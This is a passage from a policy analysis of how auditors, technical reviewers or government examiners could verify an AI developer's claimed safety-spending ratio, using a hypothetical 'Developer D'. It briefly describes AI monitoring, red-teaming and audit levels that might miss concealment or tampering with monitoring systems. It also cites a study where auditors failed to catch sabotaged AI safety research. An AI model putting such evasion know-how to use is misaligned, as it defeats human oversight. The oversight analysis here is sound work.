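*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that on 19 October 2026 the AICPA announced an assurance certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. It is being piloted, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. The certification assesses how a company's AI behaves, and nothing published about it suggests that it would cover research spending.

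AIUC already shares the work on an earlier certificate, AIUC-1, with accounting firms. Schellman (2026), the first firm authorised to audit against that standard, collects audit evidence and writes detailed reports. AIUC runs the technical tests, which involve thousands of attempts to make an agent misbehave, and issues the certificate. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that won full accreditation in November, says it reviews production code, configuration and logs. AIUC accredited it after watching it audit Cresta, which sells AI for customer service.

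Sensiba's reviewers can evidently read a developer's technical records, as D's accountant would need to do with the job logs. But AIUC-1 reverses the roles that AT-C 205 gives the accountant and the specialist. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, decides which accountants may take part and signs the certificate, and it also sells insurance to the same market. If D followed this model, accountants would handle the invoices and logs, while people who understand the research would make and sign the decision on the 0.6 billion.

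## The case for technical auditors with machine-learning expertise

Most people who could judge D's overlapping work are employees of AI developers. Outside the companies, a few nonprofits and government institutes test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack, and for bad tendencies, such as deceiving users. METR and Apollo Research are two of the nonprofits, and the AI Security Institute does similar work for the UK government. Their staff can read an experiment's code and work out what it was for.

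An accountant examining D would have to borrow that skill and then sign for someone else's decision. In the example examination, the accountant's own checks on payroll, grants and chip prices found $45 million of errors, while the treatment of overlapping work could change the safety total by $600 million. The argument for technical auditors is that whoever has the skill to decide the question with the largest effect on the total should also be responsible for the decision.

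*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for this kind of reviewer. It proposes that outside experts with deep access to confidential information verify what developers claim about safety and security. The plan covers developers' practices, such as how they prevent misuse of their models or protect them from theft. It doesn't discuss spending ratios, so applying it to D's 20 percent extends the plan beyond its original scope.

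Like the AICPA, the paper's authors have an interest in the outcome. Several work for organisations that could carry out such audits, and two work for AIUC. Miles Brundage, the lead author and a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that AIUC is one of AVERI's donors and that the institute does not plan to conduct audits itself.

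The paper warns that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". Developers want to release products quickly, and their safety teams can come under pressure to approve a model early. It cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a case where regulators left too much of the certification to the manufacturer. D's ratio depends on self-assessment throughout, because D's engineers label the jobs, its managers write the project descriptions and its finance staff set the price of chip time. An outsider who checks that these records agree still relies on D's view of what each project was, whereas a technical auditor could form a separate view.

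### Four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL). The levels run from a short test of one system, in which the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust, to permanent monitoring that should expose a company trying to cheat.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Test access to a system, some internal documents, the company's written statements | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
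| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view inside several systems, samples of training logs, compute allocation records, staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, detailed logs, internal communications about safety, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring system | Several million dollars a year |
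| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 audit would add little for D. It concentrates on how a system behaves, and the auditor largely accepts the company's own statements about company matters. According to the paper, METR's review of an Anthropic risk report was one of the first audits at this level.

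At AAL-2, auditors would rely mainly on evidence they had gathered themselves. They would see compute allocation records and could interview staff from several teams, so this is the lowest level at which an outsider could find out what D's chips were doing. They could catch careless labelling and gaps between policy and practice, but would have to assume that the sampled areas were typical and that D was not actively deceiving anyone.

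AAL-3 would help with the denominator because it includes compute accounting, the systematic tracking of computing power to confirm that a company used it as described. If D had booked a billion dollars of model development as a product cost, the training runs would still show up as chip time. According to the paper, compute accounting is technically difficult, and auditors at lower levels would take claims about compute largely on trust. An AAL-2 auditor would therefore have D's allocation records but no sure way to tell whether they were complete. AAL-4 is meant for situations such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, and seems excessive for a spending rule.

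In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as already achievable and said AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year. If significant investment began soon, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Its cost estimates are loose, but even several million dollars would be less than 0.1% of D's research budget.

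The AAL labels could confuse lawmakers because accountants also use "limited assurance" to describe the confidence a review provides. "Moderate assurance" has no equivalent among the AICPA's three levels of service. An accountant's level determines the kind of conclusion in the report, whereas an AAL also specifies how far the auditor has gone to rule out deception. A law requiring "limited assurance" over safety spending would have to specify which system applies.

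### Reading Developer D's projects

Suppose that the regulator counts a project as safety spending if its main purpose is safety, and that a technical auditor examines D at roughly AAL-2. The auditor checks a small sample of the $0.9 billion of compute that D describes as pure safety work and puts most of the effort into the $0.6 billion of overlapping work.

The auditor lists every overlapping project with its compute cost and makes 100 random picks, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its cost. Each pick represents 6 million dollars. D has no say in the selection, so it can't steer the auditor towards its most impressive safety team. Judging a whole company from one unrepresentative part is an example of what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. They also want auditors to assume the worst if a company refuses access without adequate justification. If D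 withheld projects that accounted for five of the 100 picks, the auditor would count them as non-safety work and subtract 30 million dollars from the claim.

For each project, the reviewers read four kinds of record:

- the plan, which records what the team hoped to learn when it asked for chips;
- the code, from which a reviewer can work out what the experiment measured;
- the run logs, which identify the model, the data and the hours of chip time;
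- the outputs, such as internal reports, published papers or a newly trained model.

An accountant would probably accept a job labeled "robustness evaluation" if its plan matched the label. But a reviewer who opened the logs might find that the job had spent three weeks training a model on programming exercises and that D had later released the model in its coding product. The release would be a good reason to ask what D intended at the start, though it would not prove D's intent.

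Two reviewers classify each project, and neither sees the other's answer until both have recorded a decision and a reason. Otherwise the junior reviewer might defer to the senior one, and the report would present one opinion as two. Suppose they produce these results:

| | Reviewer B: safety | Reviewer B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: safety | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Reviewer A: other | 10 | 40 | 50 |
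| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 80 of the 100, which sounds good, but two people tossing coins would also agree fairly often. If each reviewer calls half the projects safety work, chance alone would have them both say "safety" 25 percent of the time and both say "other" 25 percent of the time, so they would agree on 50 percent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

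kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

The reviewers therefore achieved 60 percent of the possible agreement beyond chance. But if each reviewer had called 90 percent of the projects safety work, chance alone would produce 82 percent agreement, so 80 percent would be slightly worse than guessing. This is another reason to measure agreement on the disputed projects, because adding hundreds of obvious cases would raise the percentage without showing that anyone could apply the definition.

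Each reviewer accepts 50 picks worth $300 million, which puts D's safety total at $1.7 billion and its ratio at 17 percent. The reviewers disagreed about a fifth of the work, but their totals match because the disagreements cancel out, so comparing only the totals would miss them. Counting only the projects that both accepted gives 16.4 percent, and counting those that either accepted gives 17.6 percent. With 100 picks, random sampling adds a margin of about 0.6 points either way.

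These results are enough to reject D's claim of 20 percent. Even on the most generous count, D has overstated its safety spending by 240 million dollars, more than twice the materiality threshold of 100 million. The results would also confirm compliance with a 15 percent minimum, since D would pass on the strictest count even after allowing for sampling error. With a 17 percent minimum, the auditor could not say whether D had complied. Reading four times as many projects would halve the sampling margin, but the reviewers would probably still disagree about a fifth of them.

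Kappa also helps to show, before anyone gives an opinion, whether the criteria are measurable enough for AT-C 105. A kappa of 0.6 is weak evidence that they are. A widely used 1977 scale by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch puts 0.6 at the top of "moderate" agreement, although they admitted that their dividing lines were arbitrary. Klaus Krippendorff, who wrote a standard textbook on classifying texts, advised researchers to look for about 0.8 on a similar measure and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8. Nobody has set a threshold for safety spending. Brundage and colleagues suggest tracking agreement between auditors as a measure of audit quality, but they don't set a threshold for it.

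An auditor could raise the reviewers' kappa by training them on examples the regulator had already decided, and could ask a third reviewer to settle disagreements. The report should still give the kappa from before any discussion, because reviewers agree more after talking a case through. High agreement would not prove the reviewers right, since two former colleagues from the same laboratory might both count all instruction training as safety work and get a perfect score.

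### Rules for overlapping work

Four kinds of project account for much of the difficulty.

In training on human preferences, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. The method can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. It also makes a model pleasant and useful, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT.

Interpretability research, which looks inside a model, might reveal a hidden goal that testing would miss. The same knowledge could help engineers find out why a model fails at arithmetic, or make it cheaper to run.

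In monitoring, a second system checks an AI agent's actions and flags or blocks suspicious ones. This limits the damage a misbehaving model can do, but a bank would probably also insist on it before giving an agent access to its accounts.

In red-teaming, testers try to make a model do harmful things so that the developer can fix the weaknesses. Some test whether the model will help with biological weapons, and others test whether it will give rude replies that would embarrass a corporate customer.

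A main-purpose rule counts a project in full if safety is its principal aim and leaves it out otherwise. Anthropic treats its own compute similarly, with ties going to capability. The rule is easy to explain, but it depends on intentions, and researchers would soon learn to describe their plans as safety work. A reviewer could look for better evidence by checking who asked for the project, which budget competed for the chips, and what result would have led the team to stop. A small change in a reviewer's view can also add a whole $50 million project to the safety total or remove it.

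With fixed fractions, the regulator publishes a percentage for each kind of project, perhaps 25 percent for preference training and 100 percent for interpretability. Reviewers then only have to decide each project's kind, so they should agree much more often. The fractions would be rough political compromises, and developers would have a reason to describe work as whichever kind earned the highest percentage.

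A similar problem arose in public budgeting when the European Union counted spending towards its climate target at 0, 40 or 100 percent, depending on the expected contribution. In 2022 the European Court of Auditors concluded that the 216 billion euros reported for 2014 to 2020 was too high by at least 72 billion, mostly because of farm subsidies. The arithmetic was simple, but the percentages given to some programmes were too high.

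A counterfactual rule counts only what the developer would not have spent for commercial reasons alone. This is closest to what supporters of a spending minimum presumably want, because rewarding the developer for work it would have done anyway produces no extra safety. It is also the hardest rule to check, since nobody can observe what the developer would have spent if it cared only about sales. An auditor would have to rely on approval memos, earlier budgets and the spending of less cautious competitors. Oddly, if customers started to demand monitoring, the developer's monitoring budget would stop counting, even though it protected people as well as before.

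The invented figures below show how D's 600 million dollars of overlapping compute might be divided among the four kinds, and the result under each rule. The fixed fractions are 25, 100, 50 and 75 percent, from top to bottom, and the counterfactual amounts are an auditor's guesses.

| Kind of project | Cost, million dollars | Main purpose | Fixed fractions | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
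| Training on human preferences | 300 | 0 | 75 | 30 |
| Interpretability | 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Monitoring | 140 | 140 | 70 | 40 |
| Red-teaming | 100 | 100 | 75 | 40 |
| Total counted | 600 | 300 | 280 | 160 |
| D's ratio | | 17.0% | 16.8% | 15.6% |

The main-purpose and fixed-fraction results are almost the same, but the main-purpose result depends much more on reviewers' judgment. If reviewers decided that preference training was mainly about safety, D's ratio would return to 20 percent. Under fixed fractions, an error of ten percentage points in the credit for preference training would change the ratio by only 0.3 points. Fixed fractions also leave less for a technical auditor to decide, so choosing them would weaken the case for having one sign the report. The auditor's expertise would matter most under the counterfactual rule, but the answer would also be hardest to defend.

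### Few people and no common standard

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR employs about 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research about 15 to 20, while the UK institute reports more than 100 technical staff. According to Kahn, the necessary mix of technical and governance knowledge is rare, and AI companies often hire away the people who have it. Some of the remaining experts own shares in developers or depend on them for access or money, which reduces the pool further.

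Checking spending would take fewer people than testing models, however. If two reviewers each spent two days on each of D's 100 projects, the work would take 400 person-days, or about a year's work for two people. At that rate, auditing six developers would take about 12 people. That is a small share of a few hundred, but they would have to be experienced researchers, and their employers might prefer to have them looking for dangerous capabilities. Brundage and colleagues suggest training graduate students and other academics as auditors. Former employees of a developer could join an audit in a narrow technical role without leading it.

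Reviewers who read the research itself could still make mistakes. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors with varying levels of experience in machine learning and AI safety often failed to notice compromised safety research.

Technical auditors also lack the professional structure that accountants have. Rules on licensing AI verifiers are only beginning to appear, and no long-established board can bar a bad reviewer from the profession. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and extra certificates for specialities such as cybersecurity. Their list of specialities doesn't include research accounting, which D's reviewers would need.

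The industry's own association gives a similar account of how young the field is. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practices among its members, which are leading AI developers, and says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Without technical standards, assessors design their work differently and their results are hard to compare. The report leaves out broader AI auditing and regulatory compliance, but it describes three functions of outside assessment that help to place D's case:

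- confirmation, in which outsiders check the developer's own assessment;
- robustness, in which they test the model with their own methods;
- supplementation, in which they lend the developer expertise it lacks.

Classifying D's projects would be a form of confirmation. The Forum cautions that documents describe what a system was meant to do and may not show much about how it works in practice, so a reviewer who read only D's project plans could be misled. It also says that developers should give assessors only the minimum information necessary. Brundage and colleagues want much deeper access, and the classification test could not work without it, because the reviewers would need to read unpublished code that competitors would want to see. They suggest having auditors work at the company's offices or on monitored devices, and dividing the most sensitive material among different team members.

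A formal standard for AI auditors exists, but it covers certifying management systems rather than attesting to safety spending. ISO (2025), the international standards body, published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 for organisations that certify AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its use of AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets the requirements for the system itself, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements intended to make certifiers competent and consistent. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), the British edition, describes this as a new certification market that needs specific competence criteria for staff.

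A certifier under these rules could check whether D had a documented procedure for labelling its projects and whether someone reviewed the labels. The certificate would not show a regulator whether a particular label was right, or whether the ratio was 14 or 20 percent. The standard is also very broad. IEC (2025), which publishes it with ISO, says it applies to the certification of organisations that provide, develop or use AI, which could include a retailer with a customer-service chatbot. Competence suited to that work would not qualify anyone to judge an interpretability experiment. Still, a regulator could copy the approach and write requirements for those who attest safety spending, including a minimum level of agreement on a set of test cases.

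The remaining weakness of technical auditors is that they are used to studying models and have little practice in following costs through a company. Two reviewers could agree on all of D's projects and still miss the 250 million dollars that D had added by overcharging its safety teams for chips. They might also not know how to check a grant that D had paid in credits for its own models. Brundage and colleagues cover compute accounting but not payroll, leases or the allocation of shared costs.

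The paper proposes mixed teams to cover missing skills, with accounting firms among the possible members. Brundage told Kahn that he imagined "dream teams" drawn from an audit firm, a cybersecurity testing firm, an AI safety nonprofit and perhaps a university. One lead auditor would be responsible for the whole audit, as an accountant is under AT-C 205, but the leader could be a technical organisation that hired accountants to check the costs. The paper warns that it can become unclear who is responsible when several organisations share a job.

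A regulator could also make the technical auditor's task easier by measuring the ratio in chip-hours instead of dollars, as the compute-based proposals effectively do. That would remove payroll, grants and the internal price of chips from the calculation. Someone would still have to decide how many hours on an old chip equal an hour on a new one, and safety research that relies more on people than on computing would count for less.

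## The case for government examiners

A private auditor, whether an accountant or a machine-learning expert, sees only what the developer agrees to show. If the developer refuses to hand over a project file, the auditor can count the refusal against the developer or resign, but can't force the developer to produce the file. A government examiner could have that power. US law lets national bank examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and makes it a crime to lie to them about something important.

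An examiner with similar powers over D could demand the compute logs, the messages in which engineers discussed how to label a job, and testimony from whoever approved the label. D would not choose the examiner or negotiate the fee. The examiner would also see the records of D's competitors and could order D to correct its figure, whereas an auditor could only report that it was wrong.

### Arguments for public assurance

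Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, wants the government to do the checking. According to its paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, no independent private market for assurance exists yet, so the government would have to provide assurance first and could transfer some of the work later. Under ARI's detailed plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), federal teams would test developers' models, and a standing oversight team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks would inspect the developers' safety practices.

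ARI separates two kinds of assurance. Compliance assurance checks whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, and accredited private verifiers could eventually share that work. Adequacy assurance checks whether the framework meets the federal minimum, and the government would never delegate it because the answer shapes public policy. ARI expects that officials could maintain the necessary expertise but might lack the staff to examine every developer continuously, so the government would always do some of the examinations, even if private verifiers took over most of them.

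The plan covers safety standards, not spending, but the distinction fits D's problem well. Counting chip-hours against a written definition is compliance work, while deciding whether the definition should include instruction training is a policy choice. If an accountant's specialists disagreed over such a choice, a regulator could settle it with a ruling that applied to every developer and was subject to court review.

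Two details of ARI's plan do concern money and compute. The plan would cover only developers that have trained or started training a very large model and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, so officials would need to measure part of a developer's research spending to know whether the law applied. Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI systems carry out their research. The reports would include the share of compute devoted to autonomous work in each of several categories, one of which covers safety, evaluation and oversight. Examiners would therefore receive part of D's numerator every quarter, but not the part that covers safety work directed by people.

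The Institute for Progress (IFP) also wants more government capacity but is warier of compulsion. It wants companies to publish how they divide compute between tasks, though it advises against a legal mandate. It also wants the US government's AI testing centre to place staff inside developers and to write guidelines on the right split between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. Such guidelines could become the first official criteria for a safety spending ratio. IFP says new policies should avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, and an office that could order companies to move billions of dollars of compute might be open to such misuse.

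A spending ratio describes a whole company, so it suits the approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which would regulate the large developer instead of each model. Ball and Ramakrishnan borrow this approach from finance and insurance, and favor it partly because models change so quickly. But they also point to the government's lack of technical expertise, and they doubt that auditing how laboratories measure training compute would make anyone safer. Their doubts concern laws that apply only above a set amount of training compute, though government examiners checking a spending ratio would face some of the same questions, such as whether to count a failed training run twice when engineers restart it from an earlier point.

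### How bank examination works

The Federal Reserve assigns a dedicated team to each of the largest US banks and keeps it there all year. The team plans its reviews in advance, requests data and documents from the bank, reads them, questions managers and tests a sample of transactions. In a loan review, for example, examiners open credit files and decide whether the bank has graded each loan correctly, and the bank has to change any grade they reject. Examiners could test D's job labels in much the same way.

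Several agencies also review very large loans together. If at least three supervised institutions share a loan of $100 million or more, the agencies can grade it once for all of them, so that one bank can't call the loan sound while another calls it doubtful. A regulator of AI developers could likewise decide once whether preference training counts as safety spending and apply that decision to every developer.

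Examiners rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, the quality of its assets, its management, its earnings, its liquidity (whether it can pay what it owes on time) and its exposure to market movements. The bank may not disclose its rating. Examiners list problems in letters as "matters requiring attention", which the bank must fix by a deadline. If it doesn't, the agency can issue a formal order, impose fines or restrict its business. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until it improved its governance, and kept the limit for seven years.

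Bank examiners start from a bank's own ledgers, risk models and internal audits rather than rebuilding its books. Large banks must also hire an outside auditor, whose working papers the examiners may read. Government examiners of D would probably rely on private work too, including D's audited accounts and its own job labels, so one early error could mislead both the auditor and the examiner.

Bank examiners aren't wholly free of industry money either. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by fees from those banks, although the agency sets the fees. A bank can also change its regulator by changing the type of licence it holds, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007. AI developers couldn't do this if they had a single federal regulator.

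### Auditing costs on defence contracts

The US Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) does something closer to checking a spending claim. The Pentagon pays many contractors their costs plus a fee, so a contractor gains by moving costs onto its government contracts, just as D would gain by moving costs into its safety total. The DCAA employs roughly 4,000 people to test whether contractors incurred the costs they claim and whether those costs are allowable.

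An allowable cost must be reasonable, belong to the contract it is charged to, and not be something the government refuses to pay for, such as alcohol or lobbying. Each year the contractor submits a statement of its costs, and DCAA auditors trace a selection of them to payroll, invoices and the formulas that divide shared costs between contracts. If they need an engineer's opinion, they can ask technical staff elsewhere in the Defense Department. The auditors then advise the official in charge of the contract, who decides what to pay.

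In a floor check, DCAA auditors arrive with little or no warning, ask employees what they are working on and compare the answers with their timesheets. An examiner could do the same at D by picking 30 jobs running that morning, finding the people who launched them and asking what each job is for. D couldn't prepare its records in advance, and researchers wouldn't need to remember an experiment from eleven months earlier.

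The DCAA also benefits from a list of excluded costs. A contractor that claims something plainly on the list can owe a penalty equal to the amount claimed, and more if the government had already rejected the same cost. An AI regulator could list kinds of work that never count as safety spending, such as training a model to write more persuasive advertisements. The list would not settle whether preference training counts, but examiners could enforce it without debating a project's main purpose.

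In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed 69 DCAA assignments and found serious deficiencies in 65. Auditors had often done too little testing, and GAO traced much of the trouble to managers who valued the number of reports more than their quality. The DCAA tightened its procedures, but by 2011 it had a backlog of more than 20,000 annual cost statements, some many years old. Congress later set a one-year limit for these audits and allowed private firms to do some of them. Examiners of AI safety spending would face the same trade-off between thoroughness and speed, because a ratio confirmed five years late would be of little use.

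### Private experts under a regulator's direction

The UK's financial regulators can use outside experts. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority or the Prudential Regulation Authority can require a report on a regulated firm from a "skilled person", usually an accounting firm, law firm or consultancy. The regulator sets the questions. The regulated firm hires an expert whom the regulator has nominated or approved, or, since 2013, the regulator can hire the expert itself. The regulated firm pays in either case, and the expert must be free to speak to the regulator directly.

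This arrangement could suit AI because few people can interpret the experiments. An AI regulator might need eight machine-learning reviewers for three months and not need them for the rest of the year. It could choose them from an approved list and write their instructions, including the rule for overlapping work, and D would pay. The regulator would still need people who knew enough to write those instructions and recognize a weak report.

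### Developer D under examination

Suppose Congress has set a minimum of 18 percent and given a regulator all of these powers. D and two rivals, E and F, fill out the same quarterly form, which breaks down compute by project, chip type and internal price. The figures are invented.

| | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported safety spending ratio | 20% | 19% | 18% |
| Share of preference training counted as safety | 100% | 25% | 0% |
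| Price safety teams pay for a chip-hour, divided by its true cost | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compute per safety researcher, million dollars | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

D's safety researchers seem to use almost twice as much compute as their counterparts at E and F. D might run larger experiments, but the examiners look for other explanations. They find the inflated internal price in the chip leases, which an accountant could also have caught. Correcting it lowers D's ratio to 17.5 percent, already below the minimum.

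The examiners then review preference training, which costs $250 million at the corrected price. D counts all of it as safety spending. If D counted only a quarter, as E does, its safety total would fall to about $1.56 billion and its ratio to 15.6 percent. If it counted none, as F does, the ratio would be 15 percent. An accountant hired only by D might never learn that the industry had three different practices. The regulator would learn this and could write one rule, perhaps after seeking public comment.

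To see whether D's treatment is defensible, the examiners read the messages between the preference-training team and the product managers. The head of the team, questioned under oath, acknowledges that the product managers requested most of the runs. For the remaining projects, the regulator brings in outside reviewers, as a British regulator might appoint a skilled person, and the reviewers accept D's labels.

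If the regulator adopts E's treatment, D is about $240 million short of the $1.8 billion it needs. The regulator might then use powers that no private auditor has, giving D 60 days to change its chip prices and correct its published ratio, and ordering it to move $240 million of compute from other research to safety over the next two quarters.

Comparing developers has limits, however. If all three had counted preference training in full, nothing in the table would have looked unusual. Examiners would also have to keep F's methods secret from D, which would make it harder for D to challenge a finding based on them. And D could still write its project plans with the examiners in mind, a problem tax authorities also face when they review companies' claims for research credits.

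### The government's current capacity

The obvious home for such examiners in the United States would be the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It opened as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models for dangerous abilities and has never examined a developer's spending.

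*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for more money for the centre, confirms that it received $10 million of the $1.85 billion given to its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). IFP puts the centre's budget nearer $15 million by including half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund, and estimates that it needs much more.

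| Annual funding for the US centre | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Congressional appropriation, 2026 | 10 |
| Appropriation plus loan, per IFP | 15 |
| IFP's estimate for a minimal centre | 26 |
| President's request for 2027 | 27 |
| IFP's estimate for a fully equipped centre | 84 |

In June, a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to write the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Obernolte also proposed an amendment raising its funding to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say what the centre would need, FedScoop reported. As of early November, the centre still received $10 million a year (Associated Press via ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

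Examining safety spending would not need a huge organisation. Ten people for each of six developers, including machine-learning researchers, accountants and lawyers, would be a staff of 60. IFP budgets $350,000 a year for a technical employee, including overheads, and at that rate the staff would cost $21 million a year. That is about 0.2 percent of D's research budget alone, but twice the US centre's appropriation.

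Hiring examiners would be harder than funding them. IFP's figure is based on a salary of about $195,000, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and IFP says the centre would have to pay more than that to attract senior researchers. Special hiring rules allow this, but leading AI companies can offer several times as much, partly in shares. An examiner who had spent two years reading the code of six developers would also be an attractive recruit for any of them.

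The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a budget of about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, and in October HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for it. AISI says its senior figures include former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their experience would help them recognise capability research labelled as safety work, but they may also hesitate to accuse former colleagues. The job is also stressful. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, citing the *Financial Times*, reported in *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* that several AISI employees had taken sick leave for stress and that many researchers in the field were resigning.

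The British institute also shows that expertise can achieve little without legal powers. It tests models by arrangement with developers and can't insist on seeing them, so it could hardly insist on seeing D's payroll. In September Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before release, although American bodies had access. Later that month, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the two companies held back further models because the White House wanted US officials to test them first.

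### Staff turnover, politics and secrecy

Bank regulators have tried to limit the pull of industry jobs. A senior US examiner must usually wait a year before working for a bank they recently supervised. ARI wants similar restrictions for AI examiners, and would also rotate the teams. Rotation matters because a permanent presence can make examiners too comfortable. A 2009 review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned from David Beim, a finance professor, found that the New York Fed's supervisors were often too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

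The revolving door between regulators and industry may be less harmful than it seems. The economists David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi studied the careers of US banking regulators and found that more regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was strict. This is easier to explain if banks hire regulators for their knowledge of tough rules than if they hire them as a reward for leniency. AI developers might be different, though, because they would also want examiners for their research skills.

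Political direction is a more immediate problem. The Trump administration remade and renamed the centre in 2025, and the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* introduced it as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". NIST lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad among the centre's duties. Officials whose job is to promote American AI companies could find it awkward to announce that one of those companies had overstated its safety spending by $250 million.

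The centre's leadership has also been unstable. Its director lost the job within days of being appointed in April 2026, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would lead the centre in the meantime. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House. ABC News said two former officials then told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report there informally. Critics fear the White House might soften or suppress findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre money and influence.

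Secrecy would make such interference harder to detect. The US centre stopped publishing its assessments during 2026, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Bank supervision is deliberately secret, because news of a poor rating could cause a run and examiners get franker answers in confidence. Secrecy can also protect regulators from embarrassment. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority refused to release a skilled person's full report on how the bank RBS had treated struggling small businesses, and a parliamentary committee published it in 2018.

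D's competitors should not see its code, but publishing D's corrected ratio would not cause a bank run. The regulator could publish the ratio, the rule for overlapping work and any overstatement, and keep the project files confidential. The Federal Reserve similarly publishes each large bank's stress-test results but not its examination ratings. ARI would also allow public summaries of the safety category in developers' quarterly filings and keep the rest of the filings secret.

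### When examiners fail

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, although the Federal Reserve had supervised it for years. Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve published a review of its own conduct, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The bank had roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, mostly with deposits that customers could withdraw at any time, and had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. The review concluded that supervisors had not appreciated how serious the bank's weaknesses were and had been too slow to make it fix the ones they found.

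When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners had noticed problems in its handling of interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but did not issue a formal finding on it until November 2022. Meanwhile, the bank had changed the assumptions in its own risk model, which made the danger look smaller without reducing it. D could do much the same by reclassifying projects when its ratio was about to fall below the minimum.

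Barr's review also blamed a change in policy. From about 2018, Federal Reserve leaders had tried to reduce the burden on banks, and staff described pressure to gather more evidence before drawing conclusions. The examiners kept their legal powers but used them more slowly. A government that disliked a safety spending minimum could weaken it the same way, without repealing it.

Even diligent examiners can apply the same rules differently. Sumit Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi studied US banks that state and federal supervisors took turns examining on the same rating scale, and found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. Two government reviewers of D's projects might therefore disagree as much as two private ones, so a regulator should measure their agreement in the same way.

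The failure of Silicon Valley Bank forced the Federal Reserve to explain itself, and it released many of its confidential letters to the bank along with the review. If examiners missed a false safety spending ratio, there might be no such failure to prompt a review. D would go on training models, its report would look normal, and the officials, whom the law largely protects from lawsuits, would have little reason to look again. ARI's August plan would have GAO review each part of the system before the law expired after nine years. Safety spending would need a check much sooner. For instance, a second team could re-examine a random sample of closed cases each year and publish how many of the original decisions it would change.

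## Can outsiders detect relabelled spending?

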